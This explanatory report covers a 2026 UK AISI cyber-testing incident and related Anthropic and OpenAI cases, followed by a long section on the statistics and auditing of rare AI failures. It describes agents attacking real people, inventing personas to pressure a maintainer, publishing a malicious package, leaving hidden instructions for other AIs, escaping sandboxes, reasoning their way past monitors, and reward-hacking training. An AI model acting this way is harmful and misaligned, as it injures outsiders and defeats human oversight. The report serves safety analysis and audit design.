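AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, which AISI carried out to compare two cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on real people and organisations over the internet without permission. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

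In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. Agents also sent harmful material to strangers and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent failures, and 9 in 43 is only a rough guide to how often the model would fail this way from a fresh start.

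AISI has found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. The episode still counts as an incident because the agents acted on people outside their permitted bounds. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left and warn the people they had contacted. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's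 Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Why did the agents do it?

AISI lists several contributing causes. The task was very hard, and in some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though other agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, which is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the test had no live monitoring.

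AISI could correct all of these without knowing why Mythos 5 had been willing to attack a stranger. Investigating that took longer. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses; Anthropic's was *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it.

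Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On a long task, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information pointing to a real maintainer with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would do harm.

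After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it carried on attacking in every one of 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25. A plain instruction therefore did far more than the evidence did, and in July the agents had received no such instruction. Three in 25 is still far too many if the instruction is all that protects a stranger. (Testers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight.)

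Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is true of many real projects. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, even though that was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which favoured continuing the attack, and they call this motivated reasoning. Their case is fairly strong, since a model that was merely confused would also make mistakes that favoured stopping. However, the case relies heavily on what the model wrote about itself.

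Anthropic revised its explanation of similar incidents in its own tests. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had called the internet a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. If the company had stopped at its first explanation, it might have corrected the network settings and left the model unchanged.

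Nobody has established where the biased reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they have no access to the training records. Anthropic, which has the records, found no single root cause. The bias did not increase over the training runs Anthropic examined, which counts against the simplest version of their hypothesis.

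Flawed training tasks may still have contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 tasks it could win by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several released models, did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that such training can cause this kind of behaviour, though Mythos 5 was trained on a very different mix of tasks. In April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of them. Some flawed tasks stayed in use, partly because human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

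### What changed afterwards?

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, it had made the promised changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and was resuming most of its evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. A live monitor can flag or block out-of-scope actions. AISI redesigned the tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and staff check that each task has a permitted solution.

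In its October summary, AISI (2026) sets the standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The rule is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to explain Mythos 5's reasoning. But tests that restrict an agent's internet access can't show everything a real attacker could do with the same model.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber tests. It also stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now try to break their own test environments first and confirm that each task is solvable. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a model that is told it has no internet access and then finds some has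 reason to doubt that what it sees is real. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI is also reviewing its arrangements with outside testers, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a model.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. The new live monitors caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A live monitor that relied on the model's reasoning could make the same mistake, so AISI's live monitor also needs to check commands and network traffic.

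Outside scrutiny can also decrease after an incident. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, and that AISI cannot compel the company to do so.

### Harm before release

Mythos 5 was already available to invited customers in July, but none of them was involved in the incident, and the harm would have come from a test. Anthropic has reported four cases of its own, all from cyber tests of the kind it runs before releasing a model. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company had left a connection open by mistake.

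In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In another, a research model that Anthropic used only internally broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran that incident from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it was probably luck that it stopped the first time.

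In OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the model used an unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test environment. The agents in these incidents reached the internet in three different ways, and a control that blocks one may not block the others.

| Incident | How agents reached real systems | A control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Testers had allowed internet access | Limits on which sites an agent can reach |
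| Anthropic | A tester had left a connection open | A check of the environment before each run |
| OpenAI | The model broke out | A second barrier, and a monitor that can stop the run |

Dangerous behaviour can also appear in internal use. Anthropic reviewed the alignment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before employees used it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours appeared only after this review, under monitoring. The think tank concludes that control should depend less on tests before deployment and more on staged access, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

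Many controls therefore need to be in place before release day. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI wants to develop new practices with companies rather than impose them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, although a full safety case at that stage is still an aspiration for the company. For the coding agent, the developer would have to prove that the practice computers are isolated before it starts training, months before anyone tests a snapshot.

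Anthropic's search for further cases shows why developers need to preserve evidence from these early stages. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access. Staff came across that group in August while collecting material for METR's independent review, and in it they found the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic found nothing else as severe, though Claude may have overlooked the same things as other Claude models. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, nobody would have found the January incident.

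### Reporting incidents and near misses

Anthropic began looking through its records in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found failures it had missed. The discovery depended on OpenAI choosing to publish.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after a misunderstanding about how low it could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In response, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, which collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs the system, cannot punish anyone, and removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives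 the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

AI developers have to report only the more serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that sign it a detailed way to comply.

| | US aviation system | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
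|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, voluntarily | Frontier developers | Companies that sign |
| To whom | NASA | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office |
| What | Near misses and unsafe conditions | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, plus some deception of the developer | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
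| Deadline | Ten days to qualify for the waiver | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The July incident would probably not have counted under SB 53. It injured nobody, and the agent deceived a software maintainer, not the agent's developer. AISI is also not a developer. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches might cover the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package, but it fits the failed attack on the maintainer less well. Neither SB 53 nor the Code would bring regulators many reports of deletions that the coding agent's permissions had blocked, though these near misses could warn other companies.

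Aviation's reporting system would need changes to work for frontier AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a detailed report would often identify the company even without its name. A waiver of penalties that is fair to a tired pilot could also let a large company escape the consequences of a careless decision. It would be better to protect the individual engineers and testers who report near misses, and to keep companies liable for harm.

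A regulator that received a report of every blocked command would have the same trouble with false alarms as the company's own reviewers. Singer and colleagues count the way California triages incident information among the early choices that will shape its system for years. Other states may copy those choices, since SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Do the fixes generalise?

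A new model that passes a test based on the last incident may have learned to leave outsiders alone, or just to recognise the test. AISI turned its incident into 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cyber challenge and outsiders the model had no permission to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on these scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

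| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
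| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behave better. In its September assessment, Anthropic credits changes in training. When it added more alignment tasks to a model's training, biased reasoning fell on a test kept out of that training. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer Claude models are also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs.

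Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that training can help, provided the extra tasks did not also make the model better at spotting tests. It does not show how much of the improvement would last outside a test, so AISI's caution on that point is justified. Anthropic is also cautious. In its own simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

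The two sets of results also differ greatly in size. Opus 5's rate was about 30% in Anthropic's simulation and 1% in AISI's. Both figures may be right, because Anthropic and AISI counted different actions and Anthropic's task had no permitted solution. But Opus 5's rate was roughly a third of Mythos 5's in Anthropic's simulation and a sixtieth in AISI's, so readers would reach very different conclusions about how the models compare depending on which result they saw.

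Progress on one test may not carry over to another. Astra behaved far better than Sol in OpenAI's own test of whether its models would attack surrounding security systems. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's scenarios, which were run before Astra's public release. Astra wrote in 89% of these runs that its commands' results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real targets. Even so, a company relying only on OpenAI's test would have expected the opposite result.

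A score of zero can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable successor might overcome those obstacles, so GPT-5.5's reasons for holding back matter when a developer decides which controls to keep for the next model.

The coding agent's company could test its fix by writing 40 variations on the "old_project" accident, with different folder names, languages and kinds of disk. It would use 20 to correct the agent and hold back the other 20, preferably written by someone outside the team. If deletions fell from 10% to zero on the first 20 but only to 9% on the others, the agent would have learned little beyond the cases used to correct it. If they fell to 1% on both sets, the fix would have generalised, at least to other badly named folders. Even that result would not show whether the agent might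 email the photographs to a stranger. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, and it expects that other gaps remain.

Controls outside the model generalise more easily. A network that blocks access to other people's systems does so whatever a model's reason for trying to reach them. But a stronger model may find a way through, as OpenAI's did, so developers need to test the block again with each new model. AISI's decision to allow internet access had been reasonable for weaker models, but nobody had set a level of ability at which staff would have to reconsider it.

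## What does a record without failures prove?

Suppose the company corrects the coding agent, releases it again and sees no unauthorised deletion in the next million tasks. The correction may have worked, but an agent that still deleted files without authorisation in one task per million, on average, would have a 37% chance of producing the same record.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. A higher failure rate makes a clean record less likely. To find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

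(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms. The right-hand side becomes −3.0 and, when p is small, the left-hand side is very close to −np. So

p ≈ 3/n

When n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what people knew before the test. The true rate could also be zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), the exact version of this calculation gives a lower bound of zero whenever the sample contains no harmful answers.

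After one million conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three per million. On a service that handles a billion conversations a day, that is as many as 3,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million, a developer needs 30 million failure-free conversations.

This assumes that the grader notices every failure. If its sensitivity is s, the chance of seeing a failure in any one conversation is only p × s, and the bound becomes

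p ≈ 3/(n × s)

| Clean conversations | Share of failures the grader catches | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day, at a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | All | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 million | Half | 6 in 1 million | 6,000 |
| 30 million | All | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 30 million | Half | 1 in 5 million | 200 |
| 60 million | Half | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

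A grader that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the number of conversations needed. If it never recognises some kind of failure, its sensitivity s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean conversations can show that such failures are rare. Developers have to measure sensitivity separately, because the clean record contains no information about it.

A bound also doesn't show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. Suppose a safety team thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 0.1% or to 0.05% of such prompts, and the test then finds no harmful answers. That result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates are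 instead 1% and 0.5%, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are good enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Software too reliable to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

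They also looked for shortcuts, such as extrapolating from a program's failure rate, which usually falls as engineers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

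Another shortcut is to combine several imperfect programs and multiply their failure rates. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if a shared mistake makes two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli worried about this, and an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supports their concern. Among 27 versions of one program, failures on the same inputs were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. The coding agent's safety case has the same weakness, since it multiplies the failure rate of permissions by that of snapshots.

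Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian inference, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. They showed that if an observer starts out with no idea of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of u more hours without one is

t/(t + u)

After t hours without a failure, the observer should therefore expect a 50% chance of another t hours without one. By the same formula, if the coding agent has completed a million tasks without a deletion, it has a 50% chance of completing another million without one, but only a 9% chance of completing another 10 million.

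Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers might build a system with such extreme reliability and not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time. One of their suggestions was to avoid needing software that reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection as well. Storing a snapshot where the agent can't reach it similarly reduces how reliable the agent needs to be.

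### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

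That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To have a good chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries would take much less driving to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the fleet matched that rate. Road tests can therefore provide good evidence about ordinary crashes but very little about the death rate.

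AI services accumulate trials much faster than cars do. The coding agent would complete 275 million tasks in nine months, and a chatbot with a billion daily conversations would pass that number in under seven hours. But most of those trials happen after release, so any failures affect real customers.

High volume also doesn't help when the target is a number of failures per year across the whole service. The coding agent's safety case claims that customers will permanently lose files less than once in ten years. To show this from the record alone, the company would need 30 years without a loss, whether it handled a million tasks a day or a billion.

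### Combining the record with a prior argument

A developer usually knows more about a system than the test record shows. For example, engineers have inspected the coding agent's permissions and tried to get past them. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the record, but the usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when a test has produced few or no failures, the details of the prior largely determine the answer.

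In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the assessor uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the agent deletes files less than once in a million tasks. Its engineers are already 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100 million. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 100 million and a 10% chance that it is just over one in a million. The odds in favour of the lower rate are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. To reach that, the company needs a record without deletions that is 19/9, or 2.1, times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, which takes about 750,000 tasks.

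| Starting point | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million | 750,000 |
| 50% confidence | 3.0 million |
| 10% confidence | 5.2 million |
| Rule of three, with no prior argument | 3.0 million |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, did this calculation for driverless cars. With 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, a company would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe, instead of 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, it would need 476 million. (The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, so the comparison is loose.)

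In the favourable case, most of the confidence comes from the prior argument, since the 750,000 tasks without a failure raise it only from 90% to 95%. If the engineers should have started at 50%, the same record would bring them to just 68%. The method guards against hidden assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it doesn't correct a starting figure of 90% that is too high.

The conservative approach also cannot support a claim stronger than the prior argument. In the example, no number of clean tasks would let the company claim a rate below one in 100 million, because the engineers' belief does not distinguish that rate from a better one. The approach also requires a lot of evidence once failures occur. In one calculation by Zhao and colleagues, a fleet that had caused 43 deaths would need to drive 79 billion miles to support a claim that would require 5 billion under conventional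 statistics.

The prior argument must rest on something other than the record. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify these without understanding the machine learning that drives the car. They can verify the coding agent's permissions and snapshots in the same way. It is much harder to see what would justify 90% confidence that a frontier model without such controls will almost never take a harmful action.

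Developers can also use the method to pace a release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company expands its use of a vehicle in stages as failure-free operation strengthens its predictions. The coding agent's company could likewise add customers in stages as the agent's failure-free record grows.

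### Where the assumptions fail for AI

All these calculations depend on independent trials, unchanged conditions of use and an unchanged system. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains why each is hard to assume for an AI service.

Conversations may share a user, a source document or a fault in the service, so 2,000 conversations can provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose the coding agent's million clean tasks came from 10,000 customers who ran 100 tasks each. If a deletion depends entirely on how a customer names folders, the hundredth task on the same disk adds almost nothing to the first 99. The company then has 10,000 independent trials instead of a million. It can conclude only that the agent would delete something on the disks of at most three customers in 10,000, which could still be 300 customers in a million.

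Agents can also affect one another's results directly, as when later agents in AISI's tests found accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some statistical methods allow for dependence between results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), for example, extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests. But a developer needs to record which tasks shared a customer or an environment before it can judge how much dependence there is.

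The conditions of use can change even if the model does not. If customers start giving the coding agent access to whole disks, and folders with misleading names appear in one task in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the agent will cause ten times as many deletions. A clean record from the earlier period does not bound the new rate.

Zhao gives an example in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If a service received nine of the easier questions for every harder one, the model would answer about 87% correctly. With equal numbers of each, it would answer about 73% correctly. Zhao also cites a study in which changing the format of questions without changing their meaning altered another model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

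The system also keeps changing. A service depends on its instructions, filters, search tools and the software that decides which model answers, as well as on the model's weights. If the coding agent's company changed one of these every week and restarted its count each time, it would never have more than 7 million tasks on one version. It could not show a failure rate below about one in 2.3 million, however many years it ran the service.

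Restarting after every small change would be too strict, but never restarting would be worse, because even a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a system less reliable by any amount. Zhao recommends that developers state in advance which changes require a new assessment. The coding agent's company might allow a new colour scheme without one, but require one for a new way of reading folder names.

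### How much evidence carries over to the next model?

A developer would like to count the old model's clean record towards the new one. Zhao and colleagues examined this for a car with updated software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the company is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version drove.

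That last figure looks absurd, since the company could apparently do better by ignoring the old car. It arises because engineers had 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal, but for the new version they have only the weaker argument that it is probably no worse. If they can argue directly that the new version meets its design goal, they should.

Past a certain point, more miles without a failure on the old version can even increase the number the new version needs. An extremely long record without failures suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, but it doesn't rule out the worst case the assessor has to consider, in which only the new version has the fault.

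A change of surroundings can also reduce the value of past evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged driverless car moving from winter to summer. It assumes 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous. Under this and its other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The paper leaves changes to the car's software for future work, but a new frontier model usually changes both the system and the way people use it.

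Developers can get some evidence of whether a new model is worse than an older one by replaying the same conversations with both. But the results may differ between tests, as they did for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would have found it hard to justify 99% confidence that Astra was no worse than Sol in any way that mattered.

A developer might instead appeal to its history, arguing that its last five models were safe and it used the same methods for the sixth. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If every one of n past products met its target, and an observer had no other information, the expected probability that the next will meet it is

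(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If five models have all met their targets, Laplace's rule of succession gives the sixth a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of meeting its own. A one-in-seven chance of missing is far too high if the target concerns a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that the developer knows the first five met their targets and that the sixth resembles them, though a more capable model may not.

Evidence about controls outside the model carries over more easily to a new model. If the company keeps the same file permissions, for example, it has good reason to count their past successes. But if the old agent never tried to get around the permissions and the new one does, those successes are little evidence that the permissions will hold.

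### Good controls or good luck?

Suppose one company's agent permanently destroys a customer's files once in ten years on average, while a rival's does so once in a thousand years. After one year, the first company has a 90% chance of a clean record and the second a 99.9% chance. An observer who sees only two clean records has almost no way to tell which agent is safer.

Luck can hide a serious fault for a long time. When a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain near Washington in 1974, anyone who counted only crashes would have recorded another safe landing. A clean record may also mean that failures happened and nobody noticed. For example, a customer might not discover for years that a folder had been deleted.

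Records of what the controls did are more informative than a count of harmless tasks. If the coding agent tried 1,000 times to delete files outside its task and the permissions stopped every attempt, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the permissions' failure rate. If the agent never tried, even a million clean tasks provide no direct evidence that the permissions work. At one attempt per million tasks, the company would wait almost three years for the agent to make 1,000 attempts in ordinary use, so engineers should try some deletions themselves. They need to vary the commands, because the agent may find a way to delete files that they did not test.

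Kaur makes a similar argument for red-teaming. Suppose a test exposes 90% of dangerous models but produces a failure in 10% of acceptable ones. If a model passes, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. At the 0.1% and 0.05% harm rates in the earlier example, a developer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much. The practice disks with folders called "old_project" give the coding agent's company this advantage, but only for a failure it already knows about. For a failure nobody has imagined, the company has only the record of ordinary use, and the bound of 3/(n × s) still applies.

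## What can auditors check when failures are rare?

In an audit, someone other than the people who did the work examines whether safety claims and controls hold up. An auditor of the coding agent has no more deletions to count than the company does, so a record without failures is weak evidence for both of them. But the auditor can also examine whatever keeps deletions rare, and can test much of it in an afternoon.

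An auditor can check whether the company followed its own procedures, whether each control works when someone challenges it, and whether the safety argument holds.

| Object of the audit | Question about the coding agent | How to check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Did staff carry out the trial restores before release? | Read dated records and interview staff | Whether the trials were difficult enough |
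| Controls | Does the agent refuse to start without a complete snapshot? | Fill a disk and give the agent a task | Whether missing snapshots are the main danger |
| Safety argument | Do the premises support less than one permanent loss in ten years? | Look for a false or missing premise | Whether staff will keep to its conditions |

A company can pass one of these audits and fail another. An auditor who challenged the safeguards on OpenAI's released products might have been satisfied with them and still missed the mistaken reasoning for leaving those safeguards off the model that broke into Hugging Face.

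Auditors need more than the published version of an argument to check it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a copy of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Sometimes outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. OpenAI once asked assessors to review only its methods and evidence, because the worst-case experiments needed equipment that few people outside the major developers have. The assessors found gaps that mattered to the decision. This kind of review can expose bad reasoning, but reviewers have to trust the developer's measurements.

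Auditors can check a developer's claims more easily when the claims are specific. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. A single counterexample would refute "the agent never starts without a complete snapshot", but "we take data loss seriously" is too vague to falsify.

### Planted failures

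To measure how many failures a monitor catches, an auditor can plant some. Suppose the auditor edits copies of 20 old task logs so that each contains an unauthorised deletion, then mixes them with 980 ordinary logs. If the monitor finds 18 of the 20, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 90%. But a worse monitor could have been lucky. To find how much worse, let s be the sensitivity at which the chance of catching 18 or more is only 5%:

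190s¹⁸(1 − s)² + 20s¹⁹(1 − s) + s²⁰ = 0.05

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least about 72% of failures like the planted ones.

| Planted | Found | Best estimate | Lower bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 72% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 60% |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 86% |

The 980 ordinary logs matter because a monitor that flags everything would also find all the planted failures. If a monitor wrongly flags 10 of the ordinary logs, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms in a day of a million tasks.

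The result also supplies the sensitivity figure that a clean record lacks. At 72%, a million tasks without a detected deletion limit the rate to 4.2 in a million instead of 3. (Each figure has a 5% chance of misleading the auditor, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.)

All this applies only to failures like the planted ones. Suppose every planted deletion used the ordinary delete command, but the agent's real deletions are split evenly between that command and overwriting one file with another. If the monitor catches 90% of deletions made with the command and none of the overwrites, its true sensitivity is 45%. Planting 2,000 deletions instead of 20 would make the auditor's estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be about 90%.

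Auditors can reduce this problem by having several people write the plants, or by reusing real failures, as OpenAI did when it tested its coding monitor on 21 severe cases. They can also have a skilled adversary try to get past the monitor. METR recently stress-tested monitoring at OpenAI, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Plants can test people too. For example, an auditor could send the coding agent's duty engineer a realistic alert at three in the morning and time how long the engineer takes to pause a test copy of the agent. One senior person should know about the exercise in case the engineer tries to contact customers.

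### Audits of models with hidden flaws

Researchers have also used planted flaws to test auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim. They taught it about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would rate highly, including things the researchers had never rewarded.

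Four teams then looked for the flaw without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim. They searched the training data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to provoke it into revealing the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

This is good evidence that deep access helps, but weak evidence of how often such an audit would succeed. By the same calculation as before, three successes in three attempts support a success rate of at least 37%. All four teams examined the same model, which had one flaw, in a game that gave them reason to expect a flaw. The auditor of a real model may have no such reason and has to decide when to stop looking.

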